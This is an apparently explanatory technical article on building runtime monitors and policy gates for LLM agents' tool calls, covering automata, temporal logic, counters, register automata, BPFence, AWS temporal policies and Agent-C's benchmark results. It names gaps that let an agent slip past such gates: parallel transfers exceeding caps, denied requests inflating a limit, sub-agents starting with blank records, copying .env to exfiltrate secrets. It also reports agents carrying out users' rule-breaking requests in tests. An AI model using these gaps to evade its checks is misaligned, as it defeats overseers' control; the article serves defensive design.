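A monitor doesn't need to reread the trace to evaluate these formulas. For "once approve", it keeps one bit and sets it to 1 when an approval arrives. For "¬transfer since approve", it keeps a bit b and updates it at each event:

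b_new = approve ∨ (b_old ∧ ¬transfer).

An approval sets b to 1, a transfer sets it to 0, and any other event leaves it unchanged. At each transfer, the monitor checks the value b had before the update, as "previously" requires. This is the same two-state automaton as for R3, with b = 1 as the state "approval ready". For longer formulas, the monitor keeps one bit for each of these operators, so every formula of this kind describes a finite-state rule.

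The reverse is not true, because temporal logic covers only part of the regular languages. Take the rule that every second call must be a status report, while the calls in between may be anything, including status reports. An automaton with two states can enforce this rule by switching state at each call. Now suppose a run starts with n status reports, followed by a different kind of call. That call is number n + 1, so the rule allows it only if n is even. Temporal logic cannot express this, because every formula has some length beyond which it gives the same result for n reports as for n + 1. In the early 1980s, the computer scientist Pierre Wolper used essentially this example to show that temporal logic cannot express every regular property.

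A formula can't express the rule because the calls between the required status reports can be anything. If status reports had to alternate strictly with other calls, a formula could compare each call with the one before it. This limit probably matters little for most safety rules, but it does affect spot checks, such as having a person review every tenth refund. A rule's author can avoid it with a regular expression or an automaton, or by having the harness number the refunds.

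### How many bits a real monitor stores

Galletta (2026), in *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF*, describes a monitor of this kind for Linux and calculates its memory use exactly. eBPF runs small programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, when events such as opening a file occur. These programs cannot loop without limit or request more memory as they run, so eBPF suits rules with fixed storage. Galletta's tool, BPFence, translates policies into eBPF programs.

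One policy stops an attacker who has taken over a process from using it to reach other machines. In this attack, the process reads a private key for SSH (a system for logging in to other computers), connects to the port that SSH uses, and then runs a command. Each step is normal by itself, and a stateless filter could only block all connections to that port or none. BPFence sets one flag when the process reads a key and a second when it then connects to the port. If the process tries to run a command after the second flag is set, BPFence kills it.

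In general, the monitor needs

|I| + 2|J| + n + M · Σ (64 + v_j · w) bits

for each process it watches, where

- |I| is the number of clauses that forbid something,
- |J| is the number of clauses with a deadline, over which the sum runs,
- n is the number of flags,
- M is the maximum number of open deadlines for each clause,
- v_j is the number of values, such as file identifiers, that clause j has to remember for each deadline, and
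- w is the number of bits for each value.

The SSH policy has one forbidding clause, two flags and no deadlines, so it needs 3 bits. The third bit records whether the process has already broken the rule. Three bits have eight combinations, but only four can occur here, because the flag for connecting can't be set before the flag for reading a key. In the program, each flag is a table entry that takes more than one bit, because the table also stores which process and which flag the entry belongs to.

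Deadlines need far more memory. Galletta extends the example by requiring every file to be closed within five seconds of being opened. For each open file, the monitor now stores a 64-bit deadline and an identifier, which is also 64 bits on a typical computer. With room for 100 open files, the total is 5 + 100 × 128 = 12,805 bits, or about 1.6 kilobytes. If a process opens more files than the table can hold, the monitor discards the least recently used entry and may miss a violation.

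Flags in BPFence never return to zero while the process is running, and the core of the language has "once" but no "since". This is enough for rules like R2 and for one of Galletta's case studies, which has the same form: no process may write to protected files unless an authorised program has run. It is not enough for R3, in which each transfer has to cancel an approval. Each flag can change only once, so n flags allow at most n changes of state in a run, while R3 may require any number.

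The total memory also depends on how many processes the monitor watches, because it keeps separate bits for each. An attacker could exploit this by reading the key in one process and starting a second process to make the connection, so BPFence copies a process's bits to any process it starts. Gates for agents have the same problem with sub-agents. If a sub-agent starts with a blank record, its caller can read a confidential file and have the sub-agent send the email.

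Copying flags does not help when the agents start separately and then cooperate. Gorla, Hennessy and Sassone considered this problem for mobile agents (programs that move between computers) in *Security Policies as Membranes in Systems for Global Computing*. Their policies progress from lists of permitted actions to limits on the number of actions, and then to finite automata that specify the order of actions. These policies apply to one agent at a time, so the paper also introduces policies for the combined behaviour of all the agents at a site. The rule that only one sub-agent may edit the database needs a policy of this last kind, because neither sub-agent's trace shows what the other is doing.

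### Combining small automata

Operators usually want to enforce many rules at once. Schneider recommends writing a policy as a collection of simple automata and rejecting a run if any of them rejects it. Running side by side, 20 automata with two states each need only 20 bits. Combining them into a single automaton is unnecessary and would require a state for every combination of their states. That makes 2²⁰ states, as many as for R7 with 20 suppliers.

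The Chinese Wall policy also splits into separate automata, one for each industry. Suppose a consulting firm has clients in three industries, with four competing companies in each. Each industry's automaton has five states, one for "no company yet" and one for each company, so it needs three bits, and the three automata need nine bits in total. A single combined automaton would have 5³ = 125 states. The combined states matter mainly when someone analyses the rules together, for example to check whether two of them conflict.

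Different parts of a system can also enforce different rules. The payment service could run the automaton for R3 by itself if it receives both the approvals and the transfers. Schneider notes that this reduces communication between components, and that only one of them then has to be trusted to enforce the rule. Other rules depend on events from several places. In the SSH example, BPFence uses a separate program for each of the three types of event, and the programs share one table of flags.

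Running automata side by side requires care when a gate blocks a call and lets the agent continue. Suppose one rule is R3 and another forbids transfers above $1,000. The user approves a transfer, and the agent mistakenly tries to send $10,000. The automaton for R3 allows the call and moves to "no approval", but the other rule blocks it. The agent then corrects the amount to $1,000, but R3 blocks the transfer because the failed attempt used up the approval. To avoid this, the gate should check the call against every rule and update the automata only if all of them allow it.

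## Which rules need counting, and when is a fixed number of states not enough?

R3 needs only two states because approvals do not accumulate. If a rule depends on how often something has happened, or on how much money the agent has sent, the monitor has to store a number. Whether a fixed number of states is enough then depends on how far that number can rise or fall, and on how many such numbers the monitor has to store.

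| Type of limit | Example | What the monitor stores | Is a fixed number of states enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on a whole session | At most three transfers | A number that stops at the cap | Yes |
| Cap on a sliding window | At most three transfers in any five minutes (R4) | The times of recent transfers | Yes, if the clock has a smallest unit |
| Cap for each recipient | At most $5,000 to any one recipient per day (R5) | A number for each recipient and day | Only if the list of recipients is fixed |
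| Balance | Never more refunds than payments (R6) | A number with no upper limit | No |

### Fixed caps

To enforce "at most three transfers in this session", a gate needs four live states, one each for zero, one, two and three transfers so far. After the third transfer, it blocks any more. Fewer states would not be enough by the Myhill–Nerode test, because the rule allows a different number of further transfers after each of these counts.

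A cap on money works the same way. If an agent may send at most $5,000 in a session, and amounts are in cents, the total can be anything from 0 to 500,000, which makes 500,001 states. All of them are necessary because, after a total of s cents, the rule allows one more transfer of 500,000 − s cents but forbids the same transfer after any larger total. This automaton is too large to draw, but storing the total takes only 19 bits, because 2¹⁹ is 524,288. Doubling the cap roughly doubles the number of states but adds only one bit.

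A monitor that reports violations without blocking them needs one extra value, for "over the cap". In Ray's construction, the monitor stores

min(n, C + 1),

where n is the true total and C is the largest number that the rule compares it with. If a rule requires a warning at $1,000 and forbids anything over $5,000, C is $5,000. A counter that stops in this way is known as a saturating counter. It loses nothing that matters, because amounts are never negative and a total above C can't come back down.

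A number that goes down as well as up can also have a fixed range. If at most three sub-agents may run at once, the gate adds one when a sub-agent starts and subtracts one when it finishes, so the number stays between zero and three. But if a rule caps net spending at $5,000 and money the agent receives adds to its budget, net spending has an upper limit and no lower one. An agent that has received $1 million may spend $1,005,000, so the monitor must be able to track any amount of credit, which a fixed number of states can't do. If the rule's author decides that credit doesn't carry over, net spending never drops below zero and a fixed number of states is enough.

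### Sliding windows

Under R4, a transfer stops counting after five minutes. A plain counter can't handle this, because a count of three doesn't show whether the oldest transfer happened four minutes ago or six. *Maintaining Stream Statistics over Sliding Windows* (Datar, Gionis and colleagues, 2002) describes the same problem for a stream of zeros and ones. The counter should go down when a one leaves the window, but the count alone doesn't show whether the element leaving is a one.

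For R4, the gate only needs to store the times of the last three transfers it allowed. When the agent proposes another, the gate checks the oldest of the three. If that transfer is less than five minutes old, so are the other two, and the gate blocks the new one. Otherwise it allows the new transfer and replaces the oldest time with the current one.

| Time of proposal | Stored times | Age of the oldest of three | Decision |
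|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | None | | Allow |
| 10:02:00 | 10:00:00 | | Allow |
| 10:04:00 | 10:00:00, 10:02:00 | | Allow |
| 10:04:30 | 10:00:00, 10:02:00, 10:04:00 | 4 min 30 s | Deny |
| 10:05:30 | 10:00:00, 10:02:00, 10:04:00 | 5 min 30 s | Allow |
| 10:06:30 | 10:02:00, 10:04:00, 10:05:30 | 4 min 30 s | Deny |

Transfers older than the three stored times cannot affect the decision, because they leave the window first. In general, a limit of k events in a window requires storing k timestamps.

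If the clock runs in whole seconds, R4 is finite-state. Each of the last three transfers is either 0 to 299 seconds old or too old to count, which gives 301 possibilities for each. Since the three are in order of age, there are 4,590,551 combinations, and a monitor could store the current one in 23 bits. Three 64-bit timestamps take 192 bits but are much easier to program.

AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, a guide from Amazon's cloud computing division, contains R4 almost word for word. Its policy counts the transfer requests of the last five minutes, including the current one, and forbids the transfer if the count exceeds three. The policy engine records a "request" event only for calls it authorises, so blocked attempts do not use up the limit. (The count covers a single session, so a policy like this can't enforce R12.)

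Some rate limits avoid timestamps by dividing time into fixed periods and starting a new count in each. In Ray's version, a trusted clock gives each event the period number ⌊t/W⌋, where t is the time and W is the length of a period. This rule is weaker than R4 because, with five-minute periods, an agent could make three transfers at 10:04:59 and three more at 10:05:00. Fixed periods suit R5 if "per day" means a calendar day.

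Sums over a sliding window can require much more memory than counts. Suppose an agent may send at most $5,000 in any 24 hours, and compare two histories:

- The agent sends $3,000 at 9:00 and $1,000 at 15:00.
- The agent sends $1,000 at 9:00 and $3,000 at 15:00.

Suppose a gate limits an agent's transfers to $5,000 within a rolling time window. In one history, the agent sends $3,000 and then $1,000. In another, it sends $1,000 and then $3,000. Both total $4,000, but once the earlier transfer leaves the window, the agent may send another $4,000 after the first history and only $2,000 after the second. The gate therefore has to store the amount and time of each transfer still in the window. Two or three records may be enough, but there could be 500,000 if the agent sends one cent at a time. A minimum transfer of $10 would reduce the maximum to 500.

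Approximate counts need less memory than exact ones. Datar and colleagues show that counting the 1s among the last N elements exactly takes a number of bits proportional to N, while estimating the count within a factor of 1 + ε takes only about (1/ε) · log² N bits. They also prove that no algorithm can produce such an estimate with substantially less memory. Their method groups the 1s into buckets whose sizes are powers of two, with larger buckets for older elements, and stores each bucket's size and the time of its newest 1. Only the oldest bucket can lie partly outside the window, so the method counts half of it. A gate could instead count the whole bucket, which might make it block a call too early but never too late. The method also works for sums of positive integers.

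Agents will seldom need this. Datar and colleagues were concerned with data such as the 300 million call records AT&T processed each day. Enforcing a limit of 10,000 emails in any 24 hours requires storing only 10,000 timestamps, or 80 kilobytes.

Another option is to let old transfers count for less and less. Datar and colleagues mention an ageing total of this kind, which a monitor can update at each step with

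new total = λ · amount + (1 − λ) · old total,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. This takes a single stored number, but it is a different rule, because a large transfer never stops counting completely. The saving also disappears if a rule applies a weighted sum from every position in the trace onwards, because the monitor then has many unfinished sums at once. *Monitoring Discounted Sum Properties* (2026) examines this case, using finite-state machines with registers that hold real numbers. For every number τ, it constructs a rule on which the monitor can settle each position within τ steps, but which no such machine with fewer than τ registers can recognise. This result doesn't apply directly to ordinary sums over a window, but it shows that clever arithmetic can't always compress several related sums into one.

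### A counter for each recipient

Under R5, the day's total for any one recipient fits in 19 bits, but the number of recipients has no limit, so no finite automaton can track every recipient's total. A single automaton for just two recipients would need about 250 billion states. In practice, a gate keeps a table with one counter for each recipient. For 1,000 recipients with 64-bit account numbers, the table takes about 10 kilobytes.

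A key is the value that determines which counter to use. For R5, each key is a pair of recipient and day. Ray shows that a gate's storage grows linearly with the number of keys it has seen, while the number of comparisons needed to find a counter grows only logarithmically. His monitor treats days as unordered labels, so it never discards a counter. A gate that knows the date can delete the previous day's counters at midnight, so its storage depends only on how many recipients the agent pays in one day.

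Ray points out that registers cannot count, so they can't replace the counters on their own. *Quantitative and Approximate Monitoring* (2021) says that most register models for infinite alphabets can't count either. A fixed set of counters is also not enough, because two recipients would eventually have to share one.

The choice of key determines what the rule actually limits. AWS uses counters of this kind in its web firewall, which can limit how many requests each visitor sends to a website. Its documentation gives an example with four requests:

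- 10.1.1.1, POST
- 10.1.1.1, GET
- 127.0.0.0, POST
- 10.1.1.1, GET

If the key is the IP address (the number that identifies a device on a network), the first address has three requests and the second has one. If the key combines the address with the request type, there are three counters, none above two, so a visitor can send more requests before reaching a limit.

The same applies to payments. If the key for R5 is an account number, someone with two accounts can receive $10,000 a day. R5 also caps only what each recipient gets, so an agent that pays 100 recipients can send $500,000 in a day without breaking it. Preventing this takes another counter, for the total across all recipients.

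### Balances with no upper limit

R6 is different because neither the rule nor the key limits how high the counter must go. As the first section showed, every possible number of unrefunded payments requires its own state, so the rule isn't regular. A saturating counter can only approximate it. If the counter stops at 1,000, after 1,500 payments the gate allows 1,000 refunds and wrongly blocks the next 500. The gate never allows too many refunds, so the approximation might be acceptable where a person can review the blocked ones.

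The exact rule is also easy to enforce. After a million payments the counter takes 20 bits, and at a million payments a second a 64-bit counter would take more than 500,000 years to overflow. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) cites earlier work that checked non-regular safety properties using monitors with registers, which have infinitely many possible states. The lack of an upper limit on the counter matters more for analysing a rule before using it, because no algorithm can answer some questions about rules with such counters in every case.

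A gate can also avoid decreasing a counter by keeping one counter for payments and another for refunds, and allowing a refund only if the refund counter is smaller. *Quantitative and Approximate Monitoring* defines a machine that can do this, because it can set a counter to zero, add one to it, and check whether one counter is at least as large as another. The gate has to compare the two counters with each other. If a monitor only adds to its counters and compares them with fixed numbers, each counter can stop once it passes the largest of those numbers, so the monitor is equivalent to a finite automaton and can't enforce R6. This is also why Ray excludes comparisons between counters from the class of rules he shows how to analyse.

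### When refunds name their payments

R6 counts refunds without checking who receives them. Suppose Ann pays $20 and Ben pays $30, and the agent then refunds Ann twice. The agent has made two refunds for two payments, so it satisfies R6 even though Ann has received $40.

The stricter rule from the first section, under which each refund must name a payment that is still open to refund, blocks the second refund to Ann:

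| Event | Open payments before | Decision under R6 | Decision under the stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment 1 from Ann, $20 | None | Allow | Allow |
| Payment 2 from Ben, $30 | 1 | Allow | Allow |
| Refund of payment 1 | 1, 2 | Allow | Allow |
| Refund of payment 1 | 2 | Allow | Deny |

The stricter rule usually takes more memory than R6. For a million open payments with 64-bit identifiers, the set of identifiers takes 8 megabytes, while the counter for R6 takes 20 bits. If the business allows partial refunds, the gate can store the amount still refundable for each payment. Each amount starts at the value of the payment and can't go below zero, so the rule needs one bounded counter for each key, as R5 does.

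This only works if the identifiers are unique. An example policy in AWS's *Temporal policies* lets an agent sell shares only if, within the past hour, someone approved a sale of the same number of shares of the same stock. The policy does not mark approvals as used, so after one approval for 100 shares, the agent can sell 100 shares of that stock twice within the hour. Giving each approval a unique identifier and allowing only one sale per identifier would prevent this.

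### Counts and sums in temporal logic

The temporal operators from the previous section can express a small, fixed limit. The rule "at most three transfers in this session" forbids a transfer that has three others before it:

always ¬(transfer ∧ previously once (transfer ∧ previously once (transfer ∧ previously once transfer))).

Each time the limit goes up by one, the formula needs another layer, so a limit of 100 emails would need a formula that mentions 101 times the action of sending an email. If the limit is set during the run, for example by a user's quota, no fixed number of layers is enough.

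Time windows make these formulas far longer. Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) adds variables for data values and time limits on the temporal operators, but each limit covers only the gap between two events, while a window covers several gaps together. *A Formally Verified, Optimized Monitor for Metric First-Order Dynamic Logic*, by Basin, Dardinier and colleagues, gives the example of a robot that must not start to move if three transmissions of the same data have failed within ten minutes, with no success in between. The MFOTL formula for this rule has six operators whose time limits must add up to 600 seconds, so it lists every way to divide 600 whole seconds among them, which makes 664,353,676,371 alternatives. The paper avoids this list by adding regular expressions to the logic, so that one time limit can cover the whole pattern.

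Sums are a more basic problem. A formula contains a fixed number of variables, so it can refer to only a fixed number of amounts at once, but a total of $5,000 may come from two transfers or from thousands. To express sums, a logic needs aggregation operators, which combine all the values that meet some condition into one number.

Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues (2015), in *Monitoring of temporal first-order properties with aggregations*, added operators for counts, sums, averages, minimums and maximums to MFOTL. One of their examples is a rule against credit card fraud, under which no user may withdraw more than $10,000 within 31 days. In slightly simplified notation, it is

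always, for all u and s: [SUM of a, where once₍<₃₁ days₎ withdraw(u, a)](s; u) → s ≤ 10,000.

The part in square brackets collects the withdrawals of the past 31 days, groups them by user u, and adds up the amounts a in each group. The result for each user is s, which the rest of the formula compares with the limit. The SUM ... GROUP BY command in SQL, the standard language for databases, does the same calculation. R4 needs a count instead:

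always, for all n: [COUNT of t, where once₍<₅ min₎ (transfer at time point t)](n) → n ≤ 3.

Including the variable t, which stands for an event's position in the trace, keeps equal transfers separate when a rule counts or sums them. In an example from Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, Bob withdraws $9 and $3 at one moment and another $3 later. Without t, the sum comes to $12 instead of $15, because the formula collects distinct pairs of user and amount, and "Bob, $3" is one pair however often it occurs. Under a rule with this mistake, an agent could send $1,000 to the same recipient ten times, and the total would still be $1,000. The AWS policies for counts and sums both include the position.

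Another trap is that a formula that groups by user gives no result, instead of zero, for a user with no matching events. This is harmless when the rule sets an upper limit, but a rule that flags every reviewer who has checked fewer than two refunds would miss those who have checked none.

Designers of policy languages have long had to decide whether to include aggregation, meaning operators such as counts and sums. *Datalog aggregates*, a proposal from the open-source cloud software project OpenStack, noted that the project's policy language could not express the many policies that depend on a count, such as the number of virtual machines with some property. It proposed adding these operators, but acknowledged that algorithms for reasoning about policies would be simpler without them.

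### Three transfers at once

A correct formula can still fail if it counts the wrong events. Agents often make several tool calls in parallel, so a new request may arrive before earlier ones have finished. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* describes an example that AWS gave when it released Dogwood, its language for temporal policies. An agent with a $5,000 limit makes three requests to transfer $2,000 each, and all three arrive before any transfer is complete. The outcome depends on whether the policy adds up requests or responses, which the engine records when a transfer succeeds.

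| Event | Sum of responses | Decision | Sum of requests, including this one | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First request, $2,000 | $0 | Allow | $2,000 | Allow |
| Second request, $2,000 | $0 | Allow | $4,000 | Allow |
| Third request, $2,000 | $0 | Allow | $6,000 | Deny |
| Total sent | $6,000 | | $4,000 | |

The policy has to count transfers that are still in progress. Adding the current request's amount to the sum of responses would not help, because each total would then be $2,000.

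Counting requests can overstate how much money has left the account. If the bank rejects the first transfer, its $2,000 still counts towards the limit. The gate could subtract failed transfers, but it would have to match each failure to its request. In AWS's system, an "error" event can mean either that the tool failed or that the policy engine denied the call. A denied call was never added to the total, so a policy that subtracted the amount of every error would let an agent raise its own limit by making requests that the engine denies.

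One-use approval (R3) can fail in a similar way. The AWS guide's version permits a transfer if no other transfer has completed since the last approval. After one approval, two parallel transfers can both meet this condition, because neither is complete when the engine checks the other. The automaton for R3 avoids this because it uses up the approval as soon as the gate allows a transfer.

Counting requests is safe only if the gate handles them one at a time. If two copies of the gate both read a total of $4,000 before either updates it, each can allow another $1,000, and the agent sends $6,000 in total. The gate therefore has to check the total and add the new amount in a single step that no other request can interrupt.

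## Which rules must follow data from one call to another?

For R5, the gate uses a data value, the recipient, to choose which counter to update. In other rules, whether a call may run depends on the data value. R7 allows a transfer only if its account number equals one that an earlier lookup returned. R8 is harder to enforce because the agent can rename, copy or rewrite the data from .env, so there may be no single value for a monitor to look for.

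### Matching one value

Suppose each approval names a file, and the agent may delete only the file named in the latest approval. If there are only three files, a monitor needs four states, one for "no approval yet" and one for each file. If agents can create files with any name, no fixed number of states is enough. As with R6, among any 1,001 files there must be two whose approvals leave a 1,000-state monitor in the same state. The monitor cannot distinguish those two approvals, so it will either allow an unapproved deletion or block an approved one.

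A register automaton avoids this by storing the name itself. *Set Augmented Finite Automata over Infinite Alphabets*, by Banerjee and colleagues, defines an automaton with k registers as a tuple (Q, Σ, δ, τ₀, U, q₀, F). Q is a finite set of states with a start state q₀ and final states F, Σ is a finite set of labels such as "approve" and "delete", and τ₀ gives the initial contents of the registers. When the automaton is in state q and reads an event with label a and value d, there are two cases:

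- If register i already contains d, the automaton follows a transition in δ for q, a and i. If there is no such transition, it stops and rejects the run.
- If no register contains d, the automaton consults the update function U. If U names a register for q and a, the automaton stores d there and follows the matching transition. If U names none, it stops and rejects the run.

One state and one register are enough for the rule about files. U maps "approve" to the register and "delete" to no register, so an approval can store a new file name but a deletion can't. The table shows a gate that uses this automaton and lets the agent continue after a blocked call.

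| Event | Register before | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| delete(report.txt) | Empty | Deny |
| approve(report.txt) | Empty | Allow |
| approve(budget.txt) | report.txt | Allow |
| delete(report.txt) | budget.txt | Deny |
| delete(budget.txt) | budget.txt | Allow |

The automaton can be this small because it only compares values. *Scoped MSO, Register Automata, and Expressions* by Piórkowski explains that a fixed number of values can relate to one another in only finitely many ways, even if there are infinitely many values to choose from. With equality as the only relation, two values are either the same or different, and three values have five possible patterns. *Bounded Synthesis of Register Transducers* (2018) similarly shows that the machines' behaviour depends on the results of comparisons and not on the values themselves. Consistently renaming every file in a trace would leave the verdicts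 unchanged. A rule under which an approval sets a maximum amount also needs the relation "less than", which Piórkowski's version of the model can include.

Michael Kaminski and Nissim Francez introduced register automata in the early 1990s. In *The single-use restriction for register automata and transducers over infinite alphabets*, Stefański (2021) shows that several otherwise incomparable types of automata and logic become equivalent if reading a register also erases it. This restriction resembles a one-use approval, but it is stricter than R3 because a failed comparison also erases the register. After an approval for report.txt, a mistaken attempt to delete budget.txt would use up the approval.

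### Storing one value or all of them

As the first section showed, R7 needs a set that can keep growing instead of a fixed number of registers. Other rules about matching values need different kinds of storage, and researchers have defined a type of automaton for most of them.

| Rule | What the monitor stores | Type of automaton |
|---|---|---|
| Delete only the file that the latest approval names | One value | Register automaton |
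| Transfer only to an account that a lookup returned (R7) | A set of values | Set augmented automaton |
| Never pay the same invoice twice | A set of values | Set augmented automaton |
| Each approval covers one deletion of the file it names, and several may be open | A set from which the monitor can remove values | History-register automaton |
| At most three transfers to any one account | A counter for each value | Class counting automaton |

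A monitor with a stack still needs a set to check that values don't repeat. Banerjee and colleagues note that even register automata with a stack can't recognise the sequences in which every value with a given label is different, as in the rule about invoices. The monitor has to compare each new invoice with all the earlier ones, but a stack gives access only to the item on top.

### R7 in temporal logic

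In metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL), R7 becomes

always, for all a and m: transfer(a, m) → once returned(a).

The parts of the formula have the following meanings:

- transfer(a, m) is true at an event in which the agent tries to send the amount m to account a.
- returned(a) is true at an event in which a lookup returns account a.
- "For all a and m" applies the rule to every account and amount, including ones that nobody knew when they wrote the rule.
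- The arrow means "if … then", so an event that is not a transfer satisfies the formula automatically.
- "Once" and "always" have the same meanings as in the earlier formulas.

The variable a links the two events because it occurs on both sides of the arrow. Without variables, the formula "transfer → once returned" would allow a transfer to any account after any lookup.

As in the rule on withdrawals, "once" can have a time limit. For a time interval I, once_I φ is true at an event if φ was true at an event whose distance in time from the current one lies in I. A stricter version of R7 could require a lookup within the last 30 minutes by replacing "once" with once₍≤30 min₎. The table gives the results of both versions on a trace of four events.

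| Time | Event | Accounts returned so far | R7 | R7 with a 30-minute limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | returned(4417) | 4417 | Holds | Holds |
| 10:20 | returned(8820) | 4417, 8820 | Holds | Holds |
| 10:45 | transfer(4417, $200) | 4417, 8820 | Holds | Violated |
| 10:46 | transfer(5501, $50) | 4417, 8820 | Violated | Violated |

At 10:45, account 4417 is in the set, but its lookup is 45 minutes old. No lookup ever returned account 5501.

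Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2017), in *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool*, describe a program that evaluates such formulas. It searches for violations, so for R7 it looks for values of a and m that satisfy

transfer(a, m) ∧ ¬once returned(a).

MonPoly evaluates the formula from its innermost parts outwards and stores the intermediate results as tables. For "once returned(a)", the table is the set of accounts in the third column above. MonPoly adds to this table at each lookup and checks each transfer against it. If the formula sets a time limit, MonPoly can also drop accounts whose lookups are too old.

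The tables have to be finite, so MonPoly rejects some formulas. The condition "¬once returned(a)" alone is true of every account that no lookup has returned, and there are infinitely many of those. MonPoly accepts the full formula for violations because transfer(a, m) first restricts a to the account in the current call.

A table can also store combinations of values, which some rules need. In the refund example that Tiffany and colleagues give, the agent may repay only a sender and an amount that appear together in a listed transaction:

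always, for all a and m: refund(a, m) → once received(a, m).

Suppose Ann sent $20 and Ben sent $30. A monitor that stores senders and amounts in separate sets would allow a $30 refund to Ann, because Ann is in one set and $30 is in the other. A monitor that stores the pairs (Ann, $20) and (Ben, $30) would block it.

MonPoly can also check rules about future events if they have a deadline, such as a rule that a manager must approve every report within six days of publication. It waits until the deadline has passed and then reports any violation. A gate can't use such a rule to allow or block publication, because it has to decide before the six days begin.

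The tables can become large, and in the worst case MonPoly's memory use grows as a polynomial in the length of the trace. People can still use it on large systems by splitting the data. In a study with Google, Basin and colleagues divided two years of logs, containing 26 billion events, into slices and monitored each slice separately.

### Checking a call while the model writes it

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies similar logic to agents. Its system, Agent-C, translates rules from a small language into first-order logic, which is ordinary logic with "for all" and "there exists". The rules are built from five predicates, where P and P′ are tools and φ₁ and φ₂ are conditions on their arguments.

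| Predicate | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forall(P, φ₁) | Every call to P satisfies φ₁ | Never remove the folder /root |
| Exists(P, φ₁) | Some call to P satisfies φ₁ | Create resource 456 at some point |
| Before(P, φ₁, P′, φ₂) | Every call to P that satisfies φ₁ has an earlier call to P′ that satisfies φ₂ | Read a file only after opening the same file |
| After(P, φ₁, P′, φ₂) | Every call to P that satisfies φ₁ has a later call to P′ that satisfies φ₂ | Close every file after opening it |
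| Seq(P, φ₁, P′, φ₂) | Calls to P and then P′ both occur and satisfy the conditions | Use resource 123 and later dispose of it |

The condition φ₂ can compare the two calls, and in a "Before" rule it can also refer to the output of the earlier one. R7 could therefore be

Before(transfer(account = a), True, lookup, output(lookup) = a).

"True" means that the rule applies to every transfer. In first-order logic, the rule requires that for every time t when the agent calls "transfer" with account a, there is an earlier time t′ when it called "lookup" and got a as the output.

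Agent-C can also query a tool's current state. For example, one rule for a shop's customer service agent requires refunds to go to the original payment method or to a gift card. The trace may not contain the original payment method, so Agent-C looks it up in the shop's database. Because the database stores this information, the monitor needs no history for this rule.

To check a proposed call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and passes the trace and the rules to Z3, a program that searches for a way to make a set of formulas true. Z3 looks for a continuation of the trace that satisfies the rules. If none exists, the trace is a bad prefix. For example, suppose the only lookup returned account 4417 and the model proposes a transfer to 8820. No continuation can add a lookup that returns 8820 before the transfer, so Agent-C rejects the call.

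An "After" rule that requires the agent to close a file it has opened, however, can still be satisfied while the file is open. Agent-C therefore doesn't flag a violation until the model tries to finish. At that point, Agent-C adds a special event after which no more calls can occur, and Z3 finds that the rule can no longer hold. Agent-C marks the run as ended in error, but it can't make the agent close the file.

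These checks take place while the model is generating the call:

1. The model generates the name of a tool.
2. It generates the arguments one at a time. If an argument has the wrong type, such as text in place of a number, Agent-C discards only that argument.
3. When the arguments are complete, Agent-C runs Z3.
4. If Z3 finds a suitable continuation, the call goes to the tool. If it finds none, or reaches its two-minute time limit, Agent-C discards the call and the model tries again.
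5. After a set number of failed attempts, Agent-C adds an error message to the history so that the model can change its approach.

Discarding a single argument requires access to the model's probabilities for each next token (a word or part of a word). Commercial providers don't fully reveal these, so with their models Agent-C has to request the whole call again. Kamath and colleagues compared the two methods on a small open model, Qwen3-8B, in a simulated shop. The model completed 42% of tasks when Agent-C discarded single arguments and 37% when it requested whole calls again. Agent-C discarded an average of 18 tokens with the first method and 257 with the second.

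The main experiments used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks for a shop (115 tasks) and an airline (50 tasks). Kamath and colleagues added 17 shop tasks and 17 airline tasks in which the user tries to make the agent break the rules. Each pair of percentages in the table compares the agent without and with Agent-C. A task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the rules.

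| Model and setting | Followed the rules | Completed the task | Carried out the harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 38% → 100% | 26% → 53% | 14% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93% → 100% | 77% → 80% | 29% → 0% |
| GPT-5, shop | 92% → 100% | 71% → 74% | 4% → 0% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35% → 100% | 17% → 36% | 6% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70% → 100% | 42% → 44% | 12% → 0% |
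| GPT-5, airline | 71% → 100% | 38% → 43% | 2% → 0% |

The first two columns of percentages are for the ordinary tasks and the last is for the added ones. The perfect scores for following the rules are expected, because Agent-C enforces the same policies that the test measures. The task completion rates are more informative. They did not fall, although stronger models gained only a few percentage points. Each setting had only 17 harmful tasks, so 29% is five tasks. Agents did not always complete more tasks with Agent-C than with other tools. On the airline tasks, Qwen3-32B completed 39% with AgentSpec, an earlier rule engine, although it broke the rules in about a fifth of the tasks.

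### Why a fixed number of copies is not enough

R8 forbids data from .env to reach the network, and all the rules so far would have to recognise that data by a value. A monitor could block any upload of a file called .env, but an agent can copy the file to a.txt and upload that instead. The rule could also cover files that the agent copied from .env, and then copies of those copies. In temporal logic, this last version forbids uploading a file f if f is .env, or if

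once copy(.env, f), or for some g: once (copy(g, f) ∧ once copy(.env, g)).

Now suppose the agent copies .env to a.txt, a.txt to b.txt, and b.txt to c.txt, and tries to upload each file.

| Files that the rule covers | .env | a.txt | b.txt | c.txt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .env | Deny | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| .env and its copies | Deny | Deny | Allow | Allow |
| .env, its copies and their copies | Deny | Deny | Deny | Allow |

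Each additional layer catches one more copy but misses the next, and a cleverer formula wouldn't solve this. Suppose x.txt contains the data from .env, y.txt contains public text, and the agent repeatedly swaps their contents through a third file. The secret data is in x.txt after an even number of swaps and in y.txt after an odd number, so an exact rule would allow an upload of x.txt only after an odd number of swaps. Temporal logic without counting can't express this rule, for the same reason that it can't require every second call to be a status report. An automaton can, because it needs only one bit per file to record whether each of the three currently contains secret data.

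This suggests that a monitor should store what each file or event contains now, instead of searching the trace for a chain of copies. It can do this with either recursive rules or labels.

### Recursive rules over a dependency graph

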